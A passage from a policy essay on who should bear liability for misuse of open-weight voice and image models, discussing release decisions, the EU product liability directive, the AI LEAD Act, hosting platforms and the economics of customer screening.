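Every rule in the table depends on the provider having customers it can screen. The maker of an open-weight model has no such customers, and it cannot repair copies already downloaded. In September 2025 Microsoft removed the code for its VibeVoice speech model after finding that people had used it in unintended ways, but copies were already circulating.

The maker's main decision is therefore whether and how to release the model. The law could require the maker to test what a moderately skilled person could make the model do after removing its safeguards, to leave certain material out of the training data, or to offer the model through accounts before publishing the weights. Some companies have withheld models voluntarily. In 2023 Meta declined to publish Voicebox, a speech model that could imitate a voice from a two-second sample, because of the risk of misuse.

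The harm caused by one more release is hard to estimate. If ten good voice models are already free to download, the maker of an eleventh could reasonably argue that it changes very little. But every maker after the first few could use the same argument, and their releases together might make the tools cheaper and better for fraudsters. Residual liability would be a crude response, because a maker facing unlimited liability for what strangers do with its model might stop publishing altogether. Honest users would then lose models that they can inspect, adapt and run without sending private data to another company.

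Curl and Rozenshtein think it may be unfair to blame a model's maker for one application's failure when hundreds of applications use the model. European law partly reflects that view. The product liability directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's consent, and then puts it on the market, as its manufacturer. A deployer that retrained an open model to produce nudes and sold the result would count as the manufacturer. The directive would then place liability on the right party, but that party might be unable to pay.

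The AI LEAD Act might be stricter. A developer would escape strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification" only if it had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. Anyone who publishes an image model today can anticipate that somebody will retrain it on pornography, so a court might deny the developer this protection.

If the maker can't reasonably control the model after release, the duty has to fall on someone closer to the harm. Many deployers run open models on rented servers, and the cloud host can shut down a service once it knows what the service does. Sites that distribute models can also refuse the most dangerous versions. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned those made to depict real people, under pressure from new laws and payment companies. Such measures are more precise than restricting the original model, which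 has far more legitimate uses than a version trained to imitate one actress.

Open models also make it harder to hold other providers liable. Dishonest customers have the most to fear from screening, so they are likely to leave first. If five of the ten risky firms in the example switched to an open model, screening the remaining 995 customers would cost the provider about $497,500 and save it only $475,000, so screening would no longer be worthwhile. The five firms that left would be as dangerous as before.
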